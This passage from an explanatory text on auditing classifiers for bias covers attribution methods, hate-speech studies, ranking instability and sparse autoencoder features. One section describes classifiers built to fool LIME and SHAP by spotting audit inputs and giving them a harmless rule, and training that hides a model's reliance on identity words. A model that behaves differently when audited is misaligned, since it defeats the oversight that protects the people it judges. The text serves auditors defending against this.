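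If the harmless words in the Monday comment stay in place and only "Muslim" and "hate" vary, adding "Muslim" first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.24, and adding it second raises it from 0.31 to 0.62. These increases of 0.19 and 0.31 average 0.25, which is the attribution for "Muslim". The same calculation gives "hate" 0.32, and the two attributions now add up to the joint effect of 0.57. On the résumé, the women's college and the chess club each get −0.06, so this method shows the penalty that occlusion missed.

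Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because a comment of 20 words has more than a million subsets. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets. SHAP, the most widely used family of such programs, can compute exact values for models made of decision trees.

The auditor also has to decide how to represent an absent input. For tabular data, SHAP often replaces the field's value with values from other people's records. If the fields are correlated, this can create impossible records, such as a pensioner who has been an adult for only two years, and the attribution then depends partly on how the classifier scores them.

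### Finding biased predictions in hate speech detection

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions can reveal biased predictions. They used comments that mention race, gender or religion from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, but excluded those with slurs because a slur is reasonable evidence of hate speech. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify the comments, and prompted three newer chat models to do the same.

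The study compared 11 attribution methods in 16 variants. These included the four methods above and several based on attention weights. For each comment, the researchers looked only at the identity words, such as "Muslim" or "woman", and took the attribution with the largest absolute size:

$$\text{reliance}(x) = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in \text{identity words}} |a_j|$$

They then measured unequal treatment directly by swapping the identity words for those of every other group:

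$$IU(x) = \left|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \right|$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the class the model predicted, $G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group in the original comment, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten for group $g'$. This quantity is called individual unfairness. If the Monday comment gets 0.62 for a Muslim, 0.40 for a Christian and 0.48 for a Jew, the mean of the last two scores is 0.44, and the comment's individual unfairness is 0.62 − 0.44 = 0.18.

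If attributions reveal bias, comments with high reliance should also have high individual unfairness. This generally held for the best methods, with statistically significant correlations in nearly every combination of group and predicted class. Occlusion worked best on BERT. On Qwen3-4B, one of the chat models, the best methods were gradient-based and combined the numbers for a word by taking the square root of their summed squares, which discards the sign. Versions that averaged the numbers and kept the sign did much worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of determining whether a word raised or lowered the score.

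The researchers took 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B made on comments about race and flagged the half with the highest reliance according to one gradient method. Individual unfairness averaged 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other. When they instead asked Qwen3-4B whether each prediction relied on bias, it flagged only 86, and these were less unfair on average than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better, but it still separated fair from unfair predictions far less well than the gradient method. Its flagged predictions averaged 4.42 points and the others 2.35.

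Reliance and unfairness agree partly because the two are measured in similar ways. Occlusion deletes an identity word, and the unfairness measure swaps it for another. An auditor who already has a list of identity words could do the swaps directly. Attribution is more useful when no obvious swap exists, as with a hobby or a turn of phrase, but the main experiments tested explicit identity words, not proxies of that kind.

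Wang and colleagues also tried using attributions to choose the fairest of several models. They had seven versions of each trained model and four of each prompted one, most altered to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average reliance, measured on a few hundred validation comments, and compared that ranking with one based on individual unfairness on separate test comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness on the validation comments. For the prompted models, that direct measurement ranked the versions perfectly.

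This is probably because reducing bias also changes how a model spreads attribution over words, so a reliance of 0.2 in one model may not mean the same as 0.2 in another. An auditor can therefore use attributions to help choose which comments to examine when auditing a single model, but a lower average reliance is poor evidence that a vendor's new model is fairer than its old one.

Whether a model counts as fairer also depends on the measure. Training BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped cut individual unfairness for race from 3.17 points to 0.50, but the gap in false positive rates between comments about Black and White people grew from 0.50 points to 5.88. None of the attribution measures predicted such gaps between groups better than chance, and neither did individual unfairness on the validation set.

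### Finding patterns nobody listed: UNMASK

The reliance score needs a list of identity words, so it has the same weakness as a deletion list. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for suspicious patterns and then tests whether the classifier depends on them.

First, the language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in the text but should not be needed for the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether a text contains any of the words "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible". A second language model checks that the code matches the description. For Civil Comments, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 223.

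In the next stage, the program looks for patterns associated with a label. It runs every pattern on 5,000 comments and calculates an odds ratio, which is the odds of a toxic label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. To pass, a pattern must have a ratio of at least 1.5 that is statistically significant after a correction for testing many patterns at once. It must then pass again on the 30% of comments that were held back. The program groups patterns that tend to occur together, keeps the best of each group, and passes on the ten with the highest overall scores.

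So far, this shows only an association in the data. The program next checks the classifier's behaviour on non-toxic comments with the pattern. If the classifier labels these toxic more often than it does comments without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the causal test.

For the causal test, GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and the second language model checks that the correct label has not changed. The effect is the average change in the classifier's probability:

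$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[p(\text{toxic} \mid x_i^{\text{edited}}) - p(\text{toxic} \mid x_i)\bigr]$$

If the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level, UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

All ten patterns passed this test on Civil Comments, for both BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the change in toxicity probability, in percentage points, for seven of the patterns.

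| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Derogatory terms | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

The program's patterns included words for six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked in the dataset, all except "male" and "female", even though it had no list of groups to look for. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity returned ten insults and no words for any of the identity groups.

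The effects in the table are probably too large. If a comment contained both a religious word and an insult, the edit tried to remove both, and UNMASK credited the whole fall in the score to each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the figures as upper limits. In a stricter test, they removed one pattern and left the others in place. Nine of the ten patterns, all except interjections, still had an effect on BERT. This suggests that the religious and racial terms do influence the score, but probably by less than 43 or 48 points.

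Retraining gives some further support. Ravuru and Srivastava used the nine patterns to build balanced groups of comments, then retrained only BERT's final layer on them. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of identity and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

The test can produce no findings, as it must to be useful. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same process on BERT classifiers that judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. In each of two collections of reviews, it found ten patterns strongly associated with the label, all lists of words like "superb" or "awful". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and none passed the test. The average change was 0.26 points in one collection and 0.67 in the other.

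The edits removed the listed words but kept each review's sentiment, which the classifiers evidently recognised from other words. The control used one model and one training run per collection, so it shows that the test can reject a strong association but not how often the test is right.

Another experiment, on pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, shows why the causal stage is needed. Three patterns affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's, although both models were trained on the same data. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, failed the causal test on both models. This last result is weak evidence, because with only 27 edited pairs the test would miss a real effect of the observed size about two times in three.

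The edits are another source of doubt. A human reviewer checked 50 edited comments from Civil Comments and found that 49 kept their correct label. But an edited comment can keep its label and still become milder or change its subject, and the classifier may respond to that instead. For example, it is hard to remove every religious word from a comment about a mosque without changing its subject.

UNMASK also finds only what a short piece of code can express. Topics and writing styles are harder to code than a list of religions, so the method would struggle with a dialect. An auditor who can see inside the classifier may do better by attributing the score to internal features that respond to the dialect as a whole.

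Nor does UNMASK distinguish insults from religious words, although most people would want a toxicity classifier to notice insults.

### Why correlated input fields make rankings unstable

Auditors often rank the input fields of a hiring or credit model by attribution and examine the highest-ranked fields. If zip code ranks third, they may suspect that it is a proxy for race. But when fields contain much the same information, the ranking can change each time the company retrains the model.

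Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such fields can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if, for any given model, it puts the field with the larger attribution higher. It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it places one field above the other in every pair.

The proof can be illustrated with income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are often correlated in lending data. Suppose that two training runs produce equally good models, but the first relies more on income and the second relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. If income ranks higher, the ranking is not faithful to the second model, where the debt ratio has the larger attribution, and if the debt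 ratio ranks higher, the ranking is not faithful to the first.

The argument applies however the attributions are calculated, so a better formula cannot avoid its conclusion. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, but the conclusion still depends on the premise that retraining can reverse the order.

Gradient boosting, a popular method for tables, shows how this happens. It builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the trees before it. If the first tree happens to split on income, it uses up most of the information that income shares with the debt ratio, and later trees have less reason to use the debt ratio. With a different random seed, the debt ratio may come first and get most of the credit. In a simplified model of this process, the favoured field's attribution exceeds the other's by a factor of

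$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives 5.3. In simulations the actual ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula exaggerates the imbalance.

US lenders must tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit. For the same person and the same data, one training run might lead a lender to cite insufficient income, and another to cite too much debt relative to income. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on the model.

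Caraker and colleagues' results are more moderate than their claim that the ranking of income and debt ratio is a coin flip. In synthetic credit data where the two had a correlation of 0.99, the order reversed only 8% of the time. In real data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, they found three pairs of correlated fields but no unstable rankings. Rankings are unstable only when the correlated fields are also about equally important, because a field that clearly matters more will rank higher in nearly every run.

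Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated fields changed order in more than 10% of the models.

Words in a sentence can overlap in the same way. When the researchers trained a small language model five times to judge sentiment, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, including "not" and "bad", had unstable rankings. However, they ranked the words by attention weights and present the result as preliminary evidence.

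### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to retrain the model $M$ times with different random seeds and average the attributions:

$$\bar{\varphi}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i)$$

where $\varphi_j(f_i)$ is the attribution of field $j$ in model $f_i$. Accidents of training then tend to cancel out. If two fields are equally important, their averages converge, and the honest result is a tie. The lender could report that income and the debt ratio were jointly the main reason for refusal.

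To decide whether two fields are tied, the auditor takes the difference between their attributions in each model and calculates

$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average difference and $s$ is its standard deviation. Five models are enough for a first check. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the data do not justify ranking one field above the other.

The closer two fields are in attribution, the more models the auditor needs to rank them reliably. To get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, the auditor needs about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in attribution and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies between runs. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models for doubtful pairs, but this can be far too few. In a dataset on breast tumours, two measures of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98. Their order reversed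 in about 45% of comparisons between single models, and still in about 30% after averaging over 25. The formula gives roughly 120 models for this pair.

An outside auditor seldom has the training data needed to retrain the model, so averaging over retrained models is rarely possible. Even when it is, the average describes the whole set of models rather than the one used to decide about the applicant.

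### The deployed model and its possible replacements

Caraker and colleagues conclude that when a proxy is correlated with an equally important legitimate field, a SHAP audit of a single model is no better than a coin flip. This is true for an audit of a company's training method, but misleading for an audit of the model now in use.

Suppose the deployed model relies heavily on zip code, but a retrained one would have relied on income instead. Applicants the deployed model rejected because of their zip codes were still penalized. An attribution that ranks zip code near the top is correct about that model, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this by calling such rankings faithful but not replicable. Averaging attributions over 25 models that nobody uses could hide that penalty.

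Attributions for the deployed model can also contain errors that more retraining does not fix. One source is the sampling that SHAP uses to save time. To measure its effect separately from that of retraining, Caraker and colleagues computed SHAP values 20 times for one fixed neural network, each time with a different random sample of background records. The ranking was unstable for 11% of field pairs, and a larger sample, which takes more computing time, reduced this to 4%. Across 20 retrained networks, the ranking was unstable for 87% of pairs, so sampling error was the smaller problem in this test.

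More computing time does not help when the method tests the model on people who could not exist, or when two proxies can substitute for each other, like the women's college and the chess club on the résumé. In those cases it is safer to change the correlated fields together to realistic values and measure the effect on the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting a total for the group, because it is more stable than the ranking of fields within the group. If the company retrains its model every month, the auditor should repeat the measurement on each new version, because the old result may no longer hold.

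### Classifiers trained to hide what they use

A company that expects an audit might train its classifier so that attribution methods miss its discrimination. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that this was possible against two of the most popular methods. Both methods run the classifier on many altered copies of an input, then fit a simple formula to the scores. The copies often look unlike any real record. A classifier that can distinguish them from real records can apply a harmless rule to the copies and a discriminatory one to real people, and the attribution will then describe the harmless rule.

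Concealment can also happen unintentionally. In 2020, Dimanov and colleagues studied models trained with an added penalty on the attribution of sensitive inputs. This training can lower the attribution on "Muslim" without removing the model's dependence on it, so a low attribution doesn't guarantee that the model treats Muslims fairly. Wang and colleagues cite the work as evidence that the technique can sometimes make both accuracy and fairness worse.

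Wang and colleagues later tried the same approach on hate speech detection, with the training objective

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures classification errors, $L_{\text{debias}}$ measures the average attribution on identity words, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. They chose $\alpha$ for fairness as well as accuracy, whereas Dimanov and colleagues had tuned for accuracy alone. This time fairness improved on many measures, with little loss of accuracy.

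They then checked whether they could still use attributions to find BERT's remaining biased predictions after this training. Occlusion and most of the gradient methods that ignore sign worked about as well as before. Attention-based methods became much less useful, especially when the training had targeted attention. Integrated gradients also got worse when the training had targeted gradients. Wang and colleagues think that Dimanov and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they looked only at the size of the attributions. Attributions can shrink on all predictions and still be larger on the biased ones than on the fair ones.

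This is reassuring about models that someone has tried in good faith to make fairer. It is weaker evidence about models designed to fool an auditor, because Wang and colleagues selected theirs for fairness. An auditor who suspects concealment should not rely on a method that the developer could have trained against, and should confirm any result with matched pairs. A well-written matched pair looks like two ordinary comments or résumés, so it contains few cues that a classifier could use to detect an audit.

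## Finding and ranking features inside the classifier

To find features that respond to a whole dialect or family of clubs, the auditor extracts the classifier's features, ranks them by their effect on the score, and works out what the highest-ranked ones respond to.

### The last layer of Toxic-BERT

The last layer is the easiest part of a classifier to read because it is only a weighted sum of the final activations. However, there are usually hundreds of activations, and nearly all of them have some weight. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, simplified the layer by fitting it again with a penalty on the weights:

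$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2 + \alpha\sum_j |\beta_j|\right)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight of activation $j$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between its two parts. The second part pushes most weights to exactly zero. The rest of the network stays the same.

On toxic comments, the new layer was 82.5% accurate, compared with 83.3% for the original. With only the five largest weights kept in each, the new layer was still 82.3% accurate, but the original fell to 55.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. An auditor who looked only at the largest weights of an ordinary last layer would therefore learn little about how it classifies inputs.

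Wong and colleagues then examined two toxicity classifiers. Earlier research had shown that the first, Toxic-BERT, treats mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. Developers had trained the second, Debiased-BERT, to avoid this. For each activation that still had a weight, the researchers made a word cloud of the words that drove it. In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for toxicity.

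In Debiased-BERT, these words no longer counted towards toxicity but made up 43% of the word clouds for harmlessness. To confirm this, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then labelled 74.4% of them "non-toxic" with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original layer, so the problem was not just a product of the sparse layer. The attempt to remove one bias had created the opposite one, which could let abuse that mentions a religion stay online.

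The score changes behind these flips may be small. In three examples that Wong and colleagues print, the score started at 0.51 or 0.52 and fell by 0.03 to 0.06, which took it below the cut-off of 0.5.

### Sparse autoencoders

Wong and colleagues treated each of the network's activations as a feature. But a single activation often responds to several unrelated patterns, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to separate these patterns into distinct features.

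The SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{h}$ into a much longer list of feature activations $\mathbf{z}$, called the sparse code:

$$\mathbf{z} = g(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $g$ sets most entries of the code to zero. In one common design, it keeps the $k$ largest entries and discards the rest. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the code:

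$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $\mathbf{v}_j$ of one feature in activation space. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the full equation includes an error term $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_j z_j \mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with values (3.2, 4.1), and the dictionary contains a dialect feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder gives this feature an activation of 5 and all the others 0, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, the reconstruction is (3, 4) and the error is (0.2, 0.1).

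Training adjusts the weights to make the error small while keeping the code sparse. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared SAE features with individual activations in a small language model. Crowdworkers found the features significantly easier to interpret. On a grammar task, fewer than 100 SAE units explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 individual activations. The comparison of counts favours the SAE somewhat because its units included error terms, each of which covers many activations. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

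### Attaching one to a classifier

The auditor first chooses a layer. Layers range from early ones, closer to the individual words, to late ones, closer to the decision. The auditor then runs many texts through the classifier, saves the activations at that layer, and trains the SAE on them without changing the classifier. For some open language models, the auditor can download a ready-made SAE instead.

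Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic. The layer they chose has 768 activations per token. Their SAE has 6,144 features, eight of which can be active for any one token.

Before using the features, the auditor should check how much the SAE misses. One test is to replace the real activations with the reconstructed ones and count how many predictions stay the same. Another, useful for an audit, is to remeasure the score gap between groups using the reconstructed activations. If the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, most of the penalty lies in the error term, so ranking the features will not reveal it.

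Many of a general-purpose SAE's features represent patterns unrelated to the classifier's task. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, an SAE designed to reduce this problem. It reads the activations of only one token per text, at the position where the model gathers information for its prediction. It can therefore learn from 10,000 to 100,000 sentences, which is few for an SAE.

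ClassifSAE has three training objectives:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{sparse}}$$

$L_{\text{SAE}}$ measures the reconstruction error. $L_{\text{class}}$ measures how well a small extra classifier can reproduce the original model's predictions from a chosen subset of the features, which pushes the features that matter for the task into that subset. $L_{\text{sparse}}$ penalises any feature active in more than a set share of texts, here 10%, because features active almost everywhere tend to duplicate each other.

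Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 features from each of seven models on four tasks, including detecting offensive tweets. They set each feature to zero and counted how often this changed the prediction on texts that activated the feature. The table shows averages over the four tasks for ClassifSAE, an ordinary SAE, and HI-Concept, an earlier method that trains its features to influence the prediction.

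| Method | Predictions changed, BERT | Predictions changed, Llama 3.1 | Texts activating a feature, BERT | Texts activating a feature, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 2.0% | 16.0% | 20% | 42% |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 17.6% | 10% | 10% |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 7.3% | 39% | 61% |

ClassifSAE's features were more specific than the ordinary SAE's and usually had more influence. HI-Concept's features had the most influence on most of the models, but the texts that activated any one of them had less in common. ClassifSAE also trained faster, taking 14 minutes on Llama 3.1 compared with 84 for HI-Concept.

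None of these tests concerned protected attributes. With only 20 features, a proxy that appears in 1% of résumés may not get a feature of its own. The measure of how much the texts had in common could also mislead an auditor, because it compares the meanings of sentences. A good dialect feature would probably score poorly because it would activate on sentences about topics as different as football, cooking and politics.

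### Matching the ranking to the question

An SAE may have thousands of features, so the auditor needs to rank them. The right ranking depends on whether the auditor wants to know what the classifier relies on in general or why it scores two groups differently.

The difference is easiest to see when the SAE sits just before the last layer. The logit is then a weighted sum of the activations, so it is also a weighted sum of the features plus an error. The weight of feature $j$ is $w_j = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{v}_j$, where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights of the last layer. Averaging the logit $s$ over each group and subtracting gives

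$$\bar{s}_b - \bar{s}_a = \sum_j w_j\,(\bar{z}_{j,b} - \bar{z}_{j,a}) + \mathbf{w}^\top(\bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_b - \bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_a)$$

where $\bar{z}_{j,b}$ is the average activation of feature $j$ in the group under study and $\bar{z}_{j,a}$ is its average in the reference group. Apart from the error term, the gap in mean logit is the sum over all features of the weight times the difference in mean activation.

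Suppose a toxicity classifier gives comments in a dialect an average logit 1.50 higher than the same comments in standard English. The auditor has equal numbers of both and finds three features that matter:

| Feature | Weight | Mean activation, dialect | Mean activation, standard | Average contribution to the logit | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
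| Dialect | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| Dropped *g*, as in "talkin" | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The insult feature has the largest average contribution, as it should in a toxicity classifier, but it adds the same amount to both groups' logits and so explains none of the gap between them. The dialect feature explains 1.32 of the 1.50 gap. Ranking by the difference in activation alone would put the dropped-*g* feature first, although it has almost no effect on the score. The three features together account for 1.46 of the gap, and the remaining 0.04 comes from the error term.

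Ranking by average contribution is even worse when the group under study is small. If only 10% of the comments were in dialect, the dialect feature's average activation would be 0.21 and its average contribution would be 0.25, less than a third of the insult feature's. But its contribution to the gap would still be 1.32.

Auditors can also use the formula to find penalties that are offset by bonuses. If a classifier penalizes women's clubs but rewards women's names, for example, both features appear near the top of a ranking by absolute contribution.

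The result is easier to interpret when the texts are matched, because in ordinary comments one group may use more insults. The insult feature will then contribute to the gap even though no proxy is involved.

The formula applies to logits, not probabilities. Adding 1.32 to the logit raises a probability of 0.21 to 0.50, which could get a comment removed, but raises a probability of 0.018 only to 0.064.

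Rare features need separate treatment. If a feature for a particular religious garment is active in 1% of comments and raises their toxicity probability by 0.30, its average effect over all comments is 0.003, so it ranks below a feature that adds 0.01 to every comment. Le Bail and colleagues therefore recommend calculating both the average over all texts and the average over the texts where the feature is active. The second average better reflects the effect on the people the feature concerns.

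### Measuring a feature's effect through later layers

If several layers lie between the SAE and the score, a feature no longer has a single weight. Its effect depends on the later layers and may vary from text to text. The auditor can measure that effect directly by changing the feature and running the rest of the classifier.

For a matched pair, let $x_a$ be the reference text and $x_b$ the text with the group signal. The indirect effect of feature $j$ is the change in the score of $x_a$ when the auditor gives that feature the value it has in $x_b$:

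$$\text{IE}_j = s\bigl(x_a \mid \text{do}(z_j = z_j^b)\bigr) - s(x_a)$$

The "do" means that the auditor sets the value by hand, adding $(z_j^b - z_j^a)\,\mathbf{v}_j$ to the activations and leaving the error term and all other features in that layer unchanged.

The skateboarding prompt scored far higher in African American English than in standard English. If copying a slang feature from the dialect version into the standard one raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.70, that feature would be responsible for much of the difference. If the probability stayed the same, the auditor would have to look for another cause.

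Testing every feature in this way is slow. With 6,144 features and 1,000 pairs, it could take more than six million runs. Marks and colleagues instead estimate the effects from the gradient of the score with respect to each feature's activation:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_j = (z_j^b - z_j^a)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{x_a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every feature in a pair, so 1,000 pairs need only 3,000 passes.

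Like gradient times input, this estimate can go wrong when the score does not change at a steady rate. The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient at several points between $z^a$ and $z^b$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_j^{\,\text{ig}} = (z_j^b - z_j^a)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{\alpha z^a + (1-\alpha) z^b}$$

where $\alpha$ takes $N$ evenly spaced values from 0 to just below 1. Marks and colleagues used $N = 10$.

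Suppose a feature adds the square of its activation to the logit. At an activation of 2 it adds 4, so setting it to zero would lower the logit by 4. The gradient at 2 is 4, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives an estimate of −8, twice the true effect. Averaging the gradient over ten points between 0 and 2 gives an estimate of −3.6. Marks and colleagues found that, in their own models, the single-gradient estimate was accurate almost everywhere except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated the effects.

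Copying values from one text to another works well when the texts differ only in a name and their tokens line up. A dialect version often has a different number of tokens, so the auditor can't tell which token's value to copy where. In that case, it is easier to take each text on its own and set the feature to zero at every token:

$$\text{IE}_j^{\,0}(x) = s\bigl(x \mid \text{do}(z_j = 0)\bigr) - s(x)$$

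If ablating a feature lowers the toxicity logit by 1.5 on average for dialect comments and by 0.2 for standard ones, the feature accounts for about 1.3 of the gap. With a single linear layer, this difference is exactly the feature's contribution in the formula for the group gap. With more layers, features can interact, so their separate effects may not add up to the whole gap.

### Why correlation is not enough

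Many tools rank features without measuring their effect on the classifier's score. Kerrigan and colleagues built one that counts how the classifier labelled all the texts that activate a feature. An auditor could use it to find features that are common among harmless comments labelled toxic. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) ranks features by how much more active they are on toxic text. A handful of these features were enough to recognise toxic English text with an F1 score above 0.90.

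Ranking features by how much more active they are on text labeled toxic than on other text takes little compute and helps find candidates, but it can't show that the classifier uses a feature. If people label comments in a dialect as toxic more often than other comments, a feature for that dialect will be more active on text labeled toxic, even if the classifier ignores the feature.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Ordinary texts can show how the model responds to the combinations of activations that occur in them, but changing one feature by hand usually creates a combination that never occurs in ordinary text. Two models could therefore give the same score to every observed text and still respond in opposite ways to removing the feature.

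For example, suppose a slang feature and a dialect grammar feature always have the same activation in the auditor's comments. One classifier raises the score for slang and ignores grammar, and another does the reverse. The two classifiers give the same scores, and in each, the two features correlate equally with the score. No statistic computed from the activations and scores can tell the classifiers apart, however many such comments the auditor collects. Setting the slang feature to zero would lower the score in the first classifier and leave it unchanged in the second.

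The proof covers correlations, differences between group averages, rank tests and probes (simple models that predict the output from the activations). It does not cover gradients, because calculating them requires access to the model, not just its activations and scores.

Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters in four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. The tasks were short questions on topics such as capitals, antonyms and arithmetic, not classification of comments or résumés. The researchers used a statistical measure to select features associated with the answer, and set each one to zero. They then checked whether two methods had correctly predicted if the model's probability for the answer would rise or fall. One method used the gradient, and the other used a probe that read the feature at the last token.

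| Model | Gradient had the right sign | Probe had the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe scored worse than a coin flip, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Many features were never active at the last token, so the probe predicted that removing them would do nothing. When the probe did predict a noticeable change, its sign matched the gradient's more often than not in every model, but it typically overestimated the effect by a factor of about seven to eleven. Probes that averaged over all the tokens mostly avoided these predictions of no change but still overestimated the effects.

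A feature strongly associated with an output can have less effect on it than a lower-ranked feature. When Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the strongest association barely changed this, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Tests on new prompts give better evidence. In every model and task tested, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation.

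Gradients predicted the effects well when Guo and colleagues changed a feature by about as much as it varies in real texts. But when the change was five times the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half for most features. Setting a feature to zero usually stays within the range where gradients are accurate, but the auditor should still confirm the top-ranked features with real ablations. Ranking the features on one set of texts and confirming them on another also helps, since a few of several thousand features will look important by chance.

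A search through SAE features can also miss something that is there. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. The researchers then ranked the SAE features by how strongly they varied with race after adjusting for credit score, income and other details. The top features had no apparent connection to race.

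Yet the model did contain a racial signal that could affect its decisions. When the researchers added a large multiple of the average difference between the two groups' activations in the middle layers, nearly all approvals for White applicants became rejections. They suggest the signal may be spread over many features, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 features was too small to isolate it. Some features may also have responded to race without anyone recognising this from the texts that activated them.

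### Labelling the features

SAE features have numbers instead of names. To label one, the auditor usually collects the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. When there are thousands of features, a language model does this and writes a short description of each. Neuronpedia, a public directory, lists such descriptions for many open models.

The descriptions can be wrong in ways that aren't obvious from reading them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia describes as responding to web development instructions. New texts written to fit this description did not activate the feature, because it responds to one programming language, Dart. Another feature was described as responding to third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. An auditor can catch such mistakes by writing new texts that fit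 the description and checking whether they activate the feature.

Short excerpts are a common source of error. Kerrigan and colleagues asked five doctoral students to explore the news classifier for half an hour with their tool, which showed only a few words around the most active token. The students often wanted to see the whole article. When someone copied an excerpt into the tool as new text, the feature sometimes activated differently because its original activation had depended on words outside the excerpt.

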